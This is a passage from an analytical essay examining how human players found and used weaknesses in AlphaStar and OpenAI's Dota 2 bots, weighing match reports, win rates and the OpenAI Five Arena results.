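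AlphaStar had learned some defence. In one Protoss game, it stopped a cannon rush that Liu describes as careless. It struggled when attackers changed the details of the rush. One Grandmaster built two Pylons in a narrow space with a cannon between them. AlphaStar correctly sent workers to destroy the buildings, but they could not all reach the cannon, and it was finished before they could destroy it. In another loss, the attacker used three Pylons to block the way to the cannon.

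These numbers may exaggerate AlphaStar's weakness to early attacks. Liu summarised each game in a line or two and may have left out early attacks that failed in games AlphaStar went on to win, which would make its record against them look worse than it was. In some of the losses, the first attack did damage but something else decided the game. The Terran agent, for instance, held off one cannon rush but could not build a second base for a long time afterwards. Human Grandmasters also lose to cannon rushes, and without their record in similar games, nobody can say how unusual AlphaStar's was.

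Liu's evidence doesn't fully support his claim that AlphaStar is "easy to be exploited". The games suggest a specific weakness, and players in a lower league benefited from it. But no single player showed that the plan would keep working against the same agent. An obvious test would have been to have a Master-league player cannon-rush the Zerg agent 20 times.

### Poor scouting

These attacks work best against a player who does not look for them. Liu found that the Zerg agent never sent a worker to scout. It relied on Overlords, which fly but are much slower, so it might see an attack coming too late. The Terran agent usually did not scout either, except against other Terrans, when it searched around its own base for hidden barracks. In one game, it searched but missed two barracks.

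The Protoss agent scouted more, though not against other Protoss players, the only ones who could cannon-rush it. In one loss to a Zerg Grandmaster, its scout saw that the opponent had not built a second base, a common sign of an early attack, and that three workers had left home. AlphaStar carried on as normal despite these signs, and the workers built Spine Crawlers at its base.

*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) describes a similar failure against Oracles, flying raiders that AlphaStar itself often used. AlphaStar, playing Zerg, had not built the defensive structures that would have protected its workers. The paper compares AlphaStar unfavourably with the researchers' own program, and the example does not show how often this happened.

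AlphaStar probably scouted so little because it could usually win without scouting. A worker that goes scouting stops gathering resources, and an agent with excellent control can often survive a surprise that would beat a person. Liu suggests a similar explanation. If so, scouting little was reasonable against the average opponent but a poor choice against anyone who knew about the habit.

### Stuck units and repeated mistakes

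AlphaStar made mistakes in some games that a much weaker human player would probably have noticed. In one game, an unranked Terran player blocked the entrance to the base with Supply Depots, buildings that Terrans often use as a wall. AlphaStar's Zerglings could have attacked the wall but ran back and forth in front of it. AlphaStar was ahead in the middle of the game but never made a proper attack, and it lost.

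In another game, AlphaStar tried to attack a cannon with Dark Templars, which fight only at close range. The opponent had surrounded the cannon with workers, so the Dark Templars could not reach it. AlphaStar kept ordering them to attack the cannon instead of killing the workers first. In a third game, a Zerg player had spread creep, a living ground cover on which Terrans cannot build, over the site for AlphaStar's second base. AlphaStar kept trying to build there for about five minutes, although the game rejected every order.

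Liu attributes such failures to a lack of reasoning. In his view, AlphaStar had learned what usually works but could not deduce what to do when it didn't. His favourite example is a loss to Lurkers, Zerg units that attack from underground, where they are invisible without a detector. For several minutes, AlphaStar's army walked into them, retreated and came back. Liu asks whether AlphaStar knew it needed a detector, but his summary of the game says it had an Observer, which can detect Lurkers, and did not replace it after the opponent killed it. So AlphaStar could build the right unit but failed to connect losing it with what was happening to its army.

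*Revisiting of AlphaStar*, a peer-reviewed article on the replays, also lists weak strategic judgement, reasoning, scouting, changes of tactics and planning among AlphaStar's limitations. It covers much of the same material as Liu's preprint, so it should not count as independent confirmation. But anyone with the game can watch the replays and check the individual mistakes, which require little interpretation.

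In a forum discussion where franzji (2019) had linked to a BlizzCon video, a player called BronzeKnee also noted the repetition, writing that AlphaStar was easily baited into traps and would then fall for the same one "again... and again... and again". He cited the longest game between its Terran agent and a Zerg player, but did not say which snapshot played it.

The final version of AlphaStar was still partly vulnerable to the tactic MaNa had used in January. Liu describes a ladder game in which a Master distracted the final Zerg agent with two Immortals and a Warp Prism, as MaNa had done. In another, a Grandmaster occupied its army for a long time with two Archons and a Warp Prism. AlphaStar lost both games, although a cannon attack had already damaged it in the first. The players may have copied MaNa, whose game had been public for months, but flying a few strong units around is also a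 common human tactic.

The Zerg agent came from a new league and had trained for 44 days but could still be distracted in the same way, which makes it less likely that MaNa had simply met one badly trained prototype. But raids like this did not always work. AlphaStar's Terran agent beat back four Hellions, fast ground vehicles that had been flown in, and the Zerg agent won a game after its opponent dropped units in several places. It could also divide its army well, for example by splitting it into three groups to surround an opponent.

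### Winning the same way every time

AlphaStar was also bad at changing plans. In one game as Zerg, it was close to winning when a Terran Grandmaster began raiding it with Battlecruisers, large warships that can teleport across the map. The raids killed workers and Overlords and gave the Grandmaster time to build more Battlecruisers. AlphaStar never found an effective counter, and by the end it was flying unarmed Overlords straight at the warships.

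In another loss, the two sides raced to destroy each other's bases, which StarCraft players call a base trade. AlphaStar was far ahead in supply, the game's measure of population, with 135 to the human player's 38. But the human destroyed buildings faster and protected his remaining ones. AlphaStar did not rebuild somewhere safe, and its army wandered around the map without finding its opponent's last buildings.

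AlphaStar's play varied little, even when nothing forced it to adapt. The Zerg agent built a second base and then Ravagers in 28 of its 30 games. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a paper about a competing StarCraft program, counted the units in AlphaStar's games against people and found that the Zerg agent built only four kinds of fighting unit against other Zerg players: Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens.

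Predictability did AlphaStar little harm on the anonymous ladder. Opponents who had never met an agent could not know that it always opened with Adepts and Oracles, and AlphaStar carried out that opening so well that it often won the game immediately. In one game, it killed 20 to 30 workers. In a rematch, though, the opponent could have built defences against Oracles before the first one appeared. The only unranked player who beat the Protoss agent did so, according to Liu, by preventing every kind of early damage and then outplaying it. Liu thought this player was really of Grandmaster standard, so the agent probably lost to a better player.

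When DeepMind announced the results, it quoted MaNa, who praised the new limits for making the games compelling. He added that as a professional he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

### The BlizzCon games against Serral

In November 2019, a few days after DeepMind published the ladder results, visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's annual convention, could play AlphaStar. Serral, the 2018 world champion, played it there and reportedly lost 4–1. That result raises the question of how serious weaknesses like these were.

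The score is fairly certain, because a poster in the discussion that franzji joined gave it with links to messages from TLO, and another viewer independently reported the same score. The races are less clear. The poster described the match as Zerg against Zerg, but someone else in the thread noticed Protoss in the linked messages. The viewer, who gave more detail, said that AlphaStar played Protoss three times and Terran and Zerg once each, and that Serral beat the Terran agent. The viewer's account is easier to believe because a match of only Zerg against Zerg would not have included Protoss units.

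Another poster complained that Serral could not use his own equipment or set up his hotkeys, the keys that players assign to groups of units and commands. A commenter elsewhere also said that Serral had played without his own setup. Neither DeepMind nor Serral is quoted on this, but the complaint is plausible at a convention booth. Playing without his own setup would be a real handicap, because professionals issue several commands a second from muscle memory. The effect on the five games is unknown.

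The viewer who described the games saw familiar strengths and weaknesses. AlphaStar had an excellent economy and controlled several Disruptors at once, which people find very hard because each fires a slow explosive that needs steering. But it left gaps between its buildings where Zerg units could run in and kill workers. In the game it lost, it also kept making units suited to an early attack long after Serral had moved on to stronger ones. The viewer thought two of AlphaStar's four wins were very narrow. He also said the agent was newer than the one on the ladder, so the result may not apply to AlphaStar Final.

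Five games against someone who has just started playing AlphaStar also don't test how it holds up in repeated play. Serral, like MaNa in December, may have faced a strong opponent with odd habits and had too little time to learn them. A 4–1 score is compatible with a true win rate of about 38 to 96 percent.

Another player at the same event came closer to the missing experiment. A commenter reported that this player, a streamer, won seven of ten games against AlphaStar, also without a warm-up or his own equipment. The commenter thought that by the end the streamer had more or less figured AlphaStar out and would win over 90 percent of another hundred games. That percentage is a guess, and seven wins in ten could still come from an even match. The report also doesn't give the order of the wins, which would help to show whether he improved as he played.

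## How had players beaten OpenAI's Dota 2 bots before the public Arena?

People beat OpenAI's earlier bots partly with tricks and partly by being better at Dota 2. In August 2017, visitors to a tournament found several tricks for beating a one-on-one bot that had just defeated some of the world's best players. A year later, two strong teams beat an early version of OpenAI Five, mostly through sounder strategy. In April 2019, the world champions, OG, reportedly tried to exploit the program's known weaknesses but lost 2–0 to a version that had trained for much longer.

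### The one-against-one bot

OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot played a much smaller game than OpenAI Five. Two players meet in a single lane, and the first to kill the other twice or destroy a tower wins (Synced, 2018). In the bot's games, both sides used the same hero, Shadow Fiend. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) describes how the bot learned through self-play, without imitating human games or using search. OpenAI did give it some help, including a few dozen sets of items to train with.

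The bot played several professionals during the week of The International, Dota 2's annual world championship. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the bot beat Blitz and CC&C 3–0 each and Pajkatt 2–1 on Monday. On Wednesday it beat Arteezy, one of the highest-rated players in the world, 10–0. Sumail, whom OpenAI considered the best at one-against-one, lost 6–0 on Thursday and called the bot unbeatable. On Friday it beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 on the main stage.

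Sumail also played Wednesday's version and seems to have beaten it 2–1. Three games are too few to conclude much, but that version was only one day older than the one that had beaten him six times in a row.

OpenAI then let visitors play the bot and try anything they liked. They played over 1,000 games. Valve offered 50 decorative outfits for Shadow Fiend as prizes for beating it, and Dot Esports reported that non-professionals had won them all by the end of the day.

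### How visitors beat it

OpenAI sorted the successful exploits into three classes. The strangest was creep pulling. Creeps, the soldiers in each lane, attack enemies who come near them. A player would run past the bot's outer defences to where its creeps appeared and get them to chase him. He repeated this with each new wave until dozens of creeps were following him around the map. His own creeps, now unopposed, reached the bot's tower and slowly destroyed it.

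The player didn't have to win a single fight, which was what the bot did best. Creep pulling also produced a kind of game the bot had probably not seen in training. Two copies of the bot would normally stay in the lane and fight over the creeps there, since the bot earned rewards for killing them, so training gave it no incentive to learn how to respond to an opponent who left the lane and took its creeps with him. A Reddit user who won a prize told others that the general strategy was to take the first tower, htxt.co.za reported.

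Other players bought an Orb of Venom, which slows the enemies its owner hits, and Wind Lace, which makes its owner faster. With both, a player could catch and kill the bot at the very start of the game, when heroes are weakest. The player then needed only one more kill to win and had an advantage in getting it. The bot had trained with the items on OpenAI's list, so it had probably never learned how far to stay from an opponent this fast.

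The remaining class used Shadow Fiend's main attack, Shadowraze, which damages enemies at a set distance in front of the hero. Some players killed the bot at the start of the game by landing three to five Shadowrazes in quick succession, which OpenAI says took a lot of skill. These players were rated 6,000 to 7,000 on Dota 2's MMR scale, where 99.99 percent of players are below 7,500. But CC&C, rated 8,900, and Arteezy, rated 10,000, had not won a game against the bot. Copies of the bot may rarely have attempted such an early kill when playing each other, which would have left the bot with little practice at avoiding one.

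All three methods worked for players weaker than the professionals the bot had beaten, and each exploited a specific gap in what the bot had learned. Enough people succeeded for OpenAI to recognise patterns. These facts make the methods much clearer exploits than anything in MaNa's single win over AlphaStar, although OpenAI did not publish how often each one worked. Creep pulling is the clearest exploit because it needed so little fighting skill, while the Shadowraze kills are the closest to ordinary good play.

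Odd behaviour alone was not enough to beat the bot. SirActionSlacks, a Dota 2 entertainer, failed to distract it by rushing it with the couriers that deliver items. Players took longer to beat the bot with normal play. *Open AI Five*, a set of seminar slides by Kollortz (2019), dates the first such win by a professional to 7 September, almost four weeks after visitors had claimed the prizes. The slides apparently don't count Sumail's wins against Wednesday's version.

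### Pajkatt's magic wand

Pajkatt had already found a weakness in the bot on Monday, before the public could play it. He bought a Magic Wand unusually early. The wand stores a charge when an enemy uses an ability in view of its owner, who can spend the charges to recover health. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight it seemed to be winning, then healed himself with the wand and other items and won.

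OpenAI says the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight but had never played against an early wand. It therefore judged Pajkatt's chances without accounting for all the health he could regain.

OpenAI added Pajkatt's items to the training list. By Thursday the bot was using Shadowraze from places where its opponent couldn't see it. When Sumail pointed this out, OpenAI discovered that the wand gains no charge from an ability its holder can't see, a rule its researchers had not known. Training against the wand had probably taught the bot this counter in three days.

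The fix worked because OpenAI knew exactly what to add. On Wednesday it had a different problem, when a new version of the bot kept losing health at the start of each game. This version had learned to bait its copies into attacking too aggressively. OpenAI used Monday's bot for the opening instead, and finished joining the two 20 minutes before Arteezy arrived. The bot later learned to deal with the bait through more self-play.

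OpenAI thought it could fix the visitors' exploits the same way it had fixed Pajkatt's. It did not think this would be enough for the five-player game, where a program would have to handle strange situations that nobody had added to its training.

### The 2018 Benchmark

OpenAI Five played its first big public match, which OpenAI called the Benchmark, on 5 August 2018. The human team included Blitz and three other players with professional experience, and OpenAI put them in the top 0.05 percent of players.

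OpenAI had simplified the game because the program could not yet play all of it. In the program's earliest matches, OpenAI had both teams use the same five heroes and banned several basic parts of the game, including wards, which let a team watch places where it has no heroes, and Roshan, a powerful monster that drops valuable items. By August, OpenAI had allowed both and raised the number of available heroes to 18. It had also slowed the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds and saw no change in how the program played.

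The rules changed again before each of the next two events:

| | Benchmark, August 2018 | The International, August 2018 | OG match, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for OpenAI Five | Won 2–1 | Lost 0–2 | Won 2–0 |
| Heroes available | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Who chose the line-ups | The teams; the audience chose the bots' heroes in game 3 | A third party | The teams |
| Couriers per team | Five that could not die | One that could die | One that could die |
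| Main items left out | Divine Rapier, Bottle and items that create or control extra units | Much the same | Items that let a player control several units |

OpenAI Five won the first two games of the Benchmark in 22 and 25 minutes. After hero selection in the first game, human observers thought the sides were about even, but the program estimated its chance of winning at 95 percent. It had trained on the small group of heroes allowed in the match, while the professionals were used to choosing from more than a hundred. Its choice of heroes may have given it a considerable advantage before the fighting began.

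For the third game, OpenAI asked the audience to choose the bots' heroes, and the audience deliberately chose a bad combination. OpenAI (2018) reported that the program's estimated chance of winning was 2.9 percent before the start. The estimate reached 17 percent at one point, but the bots lost after nearly 36 minutes.

This loss was not an exploit, because an opponent in a normal game can't choose the bots' heroes, and OpenAI Five had correctly estimated that it would probably lose with these heroes. Its estimates came from games between copies of itself, so they also suggest that it would have struggled to win with this line-up against a copy of itself.

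### Two losses at The International

OpenAI Five faced stronger teams at The International later that month. On 22 August it played paiN Gaming, a mostly Brazilian team that had already been eliminated but was one of only 18 that qualified for the tournament. The researcher Jonathan Raiman said in Synced's *Revenge of the Nerds! Humans Beat Bots at Dota 2 International* (2018) that before the game, most of OpenAI's team put their chances of winning at 30 to 40 percent.

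The bots won most of the fights and led 45–41 in kills, but they kept losing towers. Synced also criticised the bots' item choices and ward placement. paiN won after about 51 minutes.

OpenAI Five lost the second game the next day to Big God, a team of Chinese stars, three of whom had played together before. The bots took an early 9–4 lead in kills but later lost two towers while fighting Roshan, according to The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018). The teams were still about level at 23 minutes, but Big God then built a large lead in gold, bought better items and won after 45 minutes.

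PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018) explains why the bots lost despite winning fights. They usually kept up with the human teams in kills but rarely in gold. Heroes also earn gold in other ways, such as killing neutral monsters and destroying buildings, and some kills pay much more than others. Both human teams moved around the map better and took more objectives.

The bots also played worse when they fell behind. Mike Cook, an AI researcher who works on games, commented on the first game in messages collected by the pseudonymous writer gwern. Cook saw one bot cast its most important spell with no enemies nearby. Another misused a Refresher Shard, an item that makes spells available again. Cook suggested that the bots had little experience with this item because it appears only after Roshan's third death.

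In a discussion started by gwern, a viewer described a similar mistake around the 40-minute mark of the second game. OpenAI Five had killed almost the whole human team and could have attacked its barracks, buildings whose destruction would make OpenAI Five's creeps stronger. Two of the bots instead chased the last surviving hero. When that hero died, only three bots were attacking the barracks, and the humans soon paid to revive their heroes and defend the buildings.

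### Did the teams find an exploit?

OpenAI had changed an important rule about couriers only six days before publishing its account of the losses. At the Benchmark, every hero had a courier that could not die. These couriers brought a steady supply of healing items, which let the bots keep attacking when human players would have returned to base to recover. At The International, each team had one courier, and the other side could kill it.

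Raiman suspected that the bots had not fully adapted, but OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the change did not cause the losses. OpenAI said it needed to train the program more, fix bugs, and replace the remaining hand-written rules. The bots may also have lost some of the advantage they had at the Benchmark because they could not choose their own heroes.

OpenAI's staff were not certain what had gone wrong. After the first loss, they reduced the rewards that the program earned in training for things like kills and gold, hoping that it would prioritize winning more. But Raiman worried about almost the opposite problem, that the program already favored long-term goals too heavily over short-term rewards, which might have left it with less gold early on.

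The program had a weakness in long games. Berner and colleagues say that early versions prioritized big fights over gathering resources. If the bots gained an early advantage, they often won within 20 minutes. But if their opponents avoided fights, the bots could fall far behind with no way to recover, and these losses often took more than 45 minutes. Both games at The International roughly fit this description.

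Even so, the human teams mostly won by playing better. Gathering gold, destroying buildings and waiting for a good fight is normal Dota 2 strategy, and it would also work against a human team that cared too much about kills. These were also the strongest players OpenAI Five had faced. Each team won only once, and no weaker team showed that it could win the same way. A weaker team might not have survived the early fights long enough.

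PC Gamer reported that both teams spent some time trapping the bots in situations they could not escape, which is the clearest hint of an exploit. But it describes this as teasing the bots and does not suggest that it decided either game.

### OG's plan to use the bots' weaknesses

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five played OG, which had won The International in 2018. But Irpan (2019) noted that one ranking by then placed OG 11th in the world. The program had also beaten three other professional teams in private, each 2–0.

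The version that played OG had trained with eight times as much computing power as the 2018 version and had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2, up from 10,000. OpenAI (2019) found that it beat the 2018 version in 99.9 percent of games, but this exaggerates the improvement because the games used the latest edition of Dota 2, on which the 2018 version had not trained.

The rules still limited OG's options. OpenAI had dropped Lich, one of the 18 heroes, because Valve had changed his abilities. It had tried training with up to 25 heroes, but the program's play with the newer ones was not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time. The rules also excluded illusions and items such as Manta Style, Necronomicon and Helm of the Dominator, because OpenAI had not taught the program to control several units at once.

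These limits ruled out some of the usual responses to OpenAI Five's tendency to gather its heroes and attack together. One common response is split-pushing, which means attacking buildings in several places while avoiding large team fights. A commenter on gwern's thread about the match pointed out that the 17 heroes did not include the very mobile ones that are best at this.

Win.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* says OG chose its line-up for the first game to exploit the bots' suspected weaknesses against early surprise attacks and unpredictable play. Topson played Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, in the middle lane, where players don't normally use him. His teammate Ceb used Viper to intercept the bots' creeps before they reached the lane.

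Ceb's tactic somewhat resembled creep pulling. But in 2017, one player could win by diverting the creeps in the only lane that mattered, because losing one tower ended the game. OpenAI Five had two other lanes and could lose a tower without losing the game, so interfering with one lane was a much smaller problem.

OG's plan worked for a while. About five minutes in, OG killed three bots in quick succession, and OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning fell. OG still led 19–16 in kills after 18 minutes, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019). Around then, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered its own heroes in the middle lane and attacked. It now estimated its chance of winning at 95 percent.

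Win.gg credits OpenAI Five's win to its team fights, which its heroes often survived with almost no health left. OG's captain, N0tail, had thought OG had the first game won. He said afterwards that they "just had to split them up and exploit their flaws", but OpenAI Five kept finding fights it could win before OG could separate the bots' heroes.

The second game was more one-sided. OpenAI Five began destroying OG's barracks after 17 minutes and won soon afterwards. N0tail admitted the game was rough. Win.gg wrote that untested tactics might partly explain the first loss, but not the second.

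OG may not have been seriously trying to exploit the program. Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* also reported some unusual play but said OG was probably just having fun. N0tail's comment about flaws suggests that the team at least had weaknesses in mind.

The bots' weakness in long games had probably shrunk. Berner and colleagues say that later versions avoided fights and gathered resources when they were behind, as human players do. But the match against OG hardly tested this. gwern asked at the time whether OpenAI had fixed the bots' long-term strategy or only made their early game so strong that OG never got the chance to exploit the old weakness. Either way, a plan to outlast the bots was no use to OG if the bots won early.

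N0tail still thought OG could learn to beat the bots. After the match, he told the commentator Purge that OG would certainly win at least one game out of five and would win very reliably if it could play 50. He later said the bots had exploitable flaws in how they handled the fog of war. Irpan also expected somebody to find an easy way to exploit the bots once the public could play. OpenAI retired the program from professional matches but opened the Arena five days later, partly to find out whether OpenAI Five was as exploitable as the 2017 bot.

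## How did a few teams beat OpenAI Five repeatedly while it won 99.4 percent of its games?

The most successful team in the Arena won ten games in a row, mainly by avoiding fights. Its players split up, attacked buildings in different parts of the map and turned invisible when OpenAI Five's heroes came after them. These ten losses hardly changed OpenAI Five's win rate, because it played 7,257 games and almost no other team beat it more than once or twice.

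### How the Arena worked

OpenAI set up the Arena to find out whether OpenAI Five "could be consistently exploited by creative or out-of-distribution play", meaning play unlike anything in its training. The match against OG hadn't settled this. Berner and colleagues write that beating the world champions shows great skill but doesn't prove that a program can handle everything the wider community might try. In its announcement, OpenAI put the question a little more broadly, asking to what extent the program could be exploited or reliably beaten in some other way.

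The Arena opened at 6 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday, 18 April 2019, and closed 78 hours later, just before midnight on Sunday. Anyone with an account on Steam, Valve's online game service, could register and request a game against OpenAI Five or alongside it in a cooperative mode. The cooperative mode was much more popular, with 35,466 games by OpenAI's count (reproduced in Player.One, 2019), but the 99.4 percent covers only competitive games. As in the match against OG, teams chose from 17 heroes.

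OpenAI's announcement mentions no limit on attempts. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, one person played against OpenAI Five for nearly 30 hours. The average playing time was two and a half hours, enough for about three full-length games.

The program did not learn from any of this. In a Reddit Q&A during the event, archived by gwern, David Farhi of OpenAI said the team had exported a frozen copy of the network a few days earlier. They probably wouldn't replace it, he said, because the improvement would be too small to justify the technical risk. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reported that everyone faced the same version and that teams repeated whatever had worked for them.

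These were good conditions for finding an exploit if a team kept playing. But the 3,193 teams played an average of only 2.3 games each, so the 99.4 percent win rate mostly reflects games against teams that had little time to learn about their opponent.

### The games people abandoned

OpenAI Five won 7,215 of the 7,257 competitive games and lost 42. In 3,140 of those wins, the human players left before the end. Berner and colleagues say that people often abandoned games they were losing, and that some left straight after the draft because they disliked the line-ups. The program never left a game, so OpenAI counted all of these as wins.

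Without the abandoned games, the record looks slightly different:

$$\frac{7215 - 3140}{7257 - 3140} = \frac{4075}{4117} \approx 0.990$$

Counting only the games that people finished, OpenAI Five won 99.0 percent instead of 99.4. People won about one in 98 of those games, compared with one in 173 of all the games they started. GamesBeat mixed up the two counts, reporting the 4,075 wins from finished games with the 99.4 percent rate for all games.

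Neither rate is exactly what OpenAI Five would have achieved if everyone had played on. Most of the abandoned games were probably heading for a human loss, so leaving them out understates the program's win rate. But a team that left after the draft had not lost yet. If people had won the abandoned games as often as the ones they finished, they would have gained about 32 more wins, and the program's rate would be 99.0 percent. The true figure is probably between the two.

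A team could also quit whenever the draft went badly and play only with a line-up that suited its plan, which would make its record in finished games look better than its chances in a randomly chosen game. There is no sign that the winning teams did this systematically, but the Arena's rules did not prevent it.

Berner and colleagues say at one point that OpenAI Five defeated 99.4 percent of human players, but that is the share of games it won. They also report that 29 of 3,193 teams won at least once, so 99.1 percent of teams never beat it.

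### Who won

People needed 459 games to get their first win, which came six hours and nine minutes after the Arena opened. The gaming news site ONE Esports identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, who led 34–24 in kills after 45 minutes. It also mentions allegations that the human side cheated, but gives no details and does not say whether anyone investigated. Even if the allegations were true, excluding this game would still leave humans with 41 wins.

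Alpha Red's win is weak evidence of an exploit. The professional team won one long game, much as paiN Gaming and Big God had the year before, and may simply have played better that day.

The other winners were strong players too. GamesBeat reported that 115 people beat OpenAI Five in competitive mode, with an average MMR of 6,500. OpenAI put 5,000 at about the 95th percentile of Dota 2 players at the time, so the typical winner ranked well within the top 5 percent. About 63 percent of the winners held the game's highest rank, Immortal. Most players at this level are not professionals, though, and OpenAI Five had beaten several professional teams.

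Human teams also won more often as Radiant, the side that starts in the lower left of the map. Player.One reports 27 human wins as Radiant and 15 as Dire. Radiant has an advantage for both humans and bots, but OpenAI's developers said in the Q&A that the program also behaved a little differently on each side. As Dire, for instance, it put too much effort into destroying one particular Radiant tower. This may have helped people playing as Radiant, although a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time if the sides were equal.

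### How many teams won more than once?

Reports disagree on how many teams beat OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues report 29, while Player.One reports 22. WIN.gg reports 42, apparently because it confused the number of wins with the number of teams.

The reports also differ on winning streaks. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. GamesBeat says that four teams won two in a row and three teams won three, adding in brackets that one team won ten. This could mean that four teams won at least two in a row, three of those won at least three, and one of those three won ten. WIN.gg mentions only two teams with streaks of three to ten games.

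These versions can be checked against the total of 42 human wins. Every winning team must have won at least once, so each version requires a minimum number of human wins.

| Account of the streaks | Fewest wins if 29 teams won | Fewest wins if 22 teams won |
|---|---|---|
| Engadget: one team with ten, three others with three | 44 | 37 |
| GamesBeat, read as one group: ten, three, three and two | 43 | 36 |
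| WIN.gg: one team with ten, one with three | 40 | 33 |

If 29 teams won, Engadget's version is impossible and GamesBeat's adds up to one win too many. One combination that fits is a team with ten wins, a team with three, two teams with two each, and 25 teams with one. This would agree with WIN.gg's two long streaks and with GamesBeat's four teams that won at least twice running, but it is only a guess chosen to make the numbers add up.

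The reports might also differ because they count teams differently. Twenty-nine separate teams of five would include 145 players, but GamesBeat counts only 115 winning players, so some people must have won with more than one line-up. Twenty-two teams would include 110 players, close to 115. So Player.One's 22 might be the number of groups that won, while the 29 might include some groups more than once because they also won with a substitute. The paper's figure is better sourced because it comes from OpenAI's own researchers, but they do not explain what they counted as a team.

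Despite this disagreement, every report that mentions streaks has one team winning far more games than any other. That team's ten wins were nearly a quarter of all human wins.

GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win won 24 percent of their games. That figure may exaggerate how strong these teams were against OpenAI Five, because much of it comes from leaving out every team that never won. A team that won one of its six games is included, even though it may just have been luckier than a team that lost all six.

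If the 24 percent covers all the games these teams played, they played about 42/0.24 = 175 games, or about six each. Each of the 29 teams had to win once to be included, and those 29 wins alone make up 17 percent of the 175 games. The teams won 13 of the other 146 games, or about 9 percent. That probably slightly understates their chance of winning another game, because it includes losses from before a team had worked out how to win.

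Nine of those 13 extra wins belonged to the ten-win team. If the count of 29 is right, the other 28 teams had 32 wins between them, so at most four of them won more than once. Their results look much like what good players might achieve against a program that loses very occasionally. The ten-win team's streak is harder to explain this way, because even a team with a 50 percent chance of winning each game would have less than a 2 percent chance of winning ten in a row at some point in 40 games over the weekend.

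### How the ten-win team played

ONE Esports gives the most useful description of this team's method, but it does not name the team or quote its players. Berner and colleagues give only totals in their account of the Arena. The description is therefore second-hand, but it is specific and fits what OpenAI's developers said about the program.

OpenAI Five tended to gather its heroes and attack together, a style that players call a deathball. Przemysław Dębiak, one of the developers, said in the Q&A that the program had other strategies, but that its coordination in fights made this attack much more frightening than when humans tried it. A human team that met all five heroes head-on would usually lose the fight and then its towers.

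The ten-win team responded by split-pushing. The bots were strongest in fights, so the team mostly avoided fighting them. Five heroes moving together can destroy things quickly, but only in one place, so the human players went elsewhere and attacked buildings the group had left unguarded. When the group turned back to stop one of them, that player could retreat while the others kept attacking.

This alone would not be enough, because five unopposed bots could march into the human base and win first. The team slowed the bots down by cutting creeps, which means killing the enemy's creeps before they reach the base. Dota 2's backdoor protection rule makes buildings much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps with them, so the human players could hold up all five bots without fighting them. The same rule protected the bots' buildings, but a player pushing an empty lane could bring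 his own creeps along.

The bots could still hunt down players who were on their own, so the team used invisibility, which ONE Esports says the program had not properly learned to handle. A player would attack a building, turn invisible when the bots arrived and escape. This wasted the time the bots had spent crossing the map.

To win, the team had to destroy the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Its players bought items that do extra damage to buildings, so they needed only a short opening. ONE Esports says the bots reacted too slowly when they had to defend the Ancient. Once nothing else protected it, the humans could destroy it before the bots stopped them.

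The parts of the method reinforced each other. Cutting creeps gave the players in the other lanes more time, invisibility kept them alive, and the items let them end the game without first winning a fight. OG had also used an invisible hero and intercepted creeps, but it kept taking fights and losing them. The 17 available heroes may have been poorly suited to split-pushing, as the commenter thought, but at least one team managed it with them.

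OpenAI Five's handling of wards probably helped these teams too. Wards are one of the main ways to notice someone sneaking towards a building, and Dębiak said that OpenAI Five was far worse at placing them than its developers expected. It sometimes put four wards in the same spot, and Susan Zhang, another developer, suspected that it was making room for more valuable items. A hand-written script decided when to buy wards, so the network could not choose to buy more when an opponent kept disappearing.

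A viewer who had watched some of the human wins similarly thought that the bots reacted to what they could see but did not seem to suspect that a hidden enemy was planning an attack. They also did not seem to set traps for a player who kept pushing the same lane. Zhang replied that the program's play was hard to compare with human reasoning, and that the program had learned to counter the strategies it developed in training.

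*Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on fairness in matches between humans and AI, cited the games researcher Mike Cook a month before the Arena. Cook thought that being very good at a few things, such as team fights, might make a program look better at Dota 2 as a whole than it was. The ten-win team's results fit this well, since it denied OpenAI Five most of the team fights.

### Did the team find an exploit?

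Ten straight wins are good evidence that the team's method was repeatable, and ONE Esports traces the wins to particular faults in how the bots dealt with invisibility and defended their base. It is harder to say whether a team weaker than OpenAI Five overall could have used the method, because nobody reports how the ten-win team did when it played normally, or how good its players were.

Split-pushing is an ordinary strategy that good teams use against each other, so it is less clearly an exploit than the creep pulling that beat the 2017 bot. A human team that always grouped up and never defended its base would lose to split-pushing too. But human professionals would normally change something after the third or fourth loss, and OpenAI Five could not.

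Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, drew a more favourable conclusion from the Arena, telling GamesBeat that the Dota community had teamed up and catalogued every weakness but that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that beat hand-programmed bots. ONE Esports also reported that players shared ideas in Reddit threads and on Discord. In the Q&A, one player pointed out that the bots could not see the area covered by Shrapnel, a damaging spell, and walked into it until it hurt them.

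The results mostly support Brockman on this narrower point. If somebody had found an easy trick and posted it online, many teams should have started winning. WIN.gg reported that three teams had won after the first 1,000 games. In the remaining 6,257 games, between 19 and 26 more teams won for the first time, depending on which total is right. That is three or four new winners per thousand games, about the same rate as before. By contrast, when 50 prizes were offered for beating the one-against-one bot in 2017, amateurs had claimed them all by the end of the day.

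The ten-win team's method was much harder to copy. It required five players who could spread out without getting caught, cut creeps at the right moments and stay patient while OpenAI Five attacked their base. Most groups also had only a few games to practise. The event lasted 78 hours, and a longer one might have produced more teams like this.

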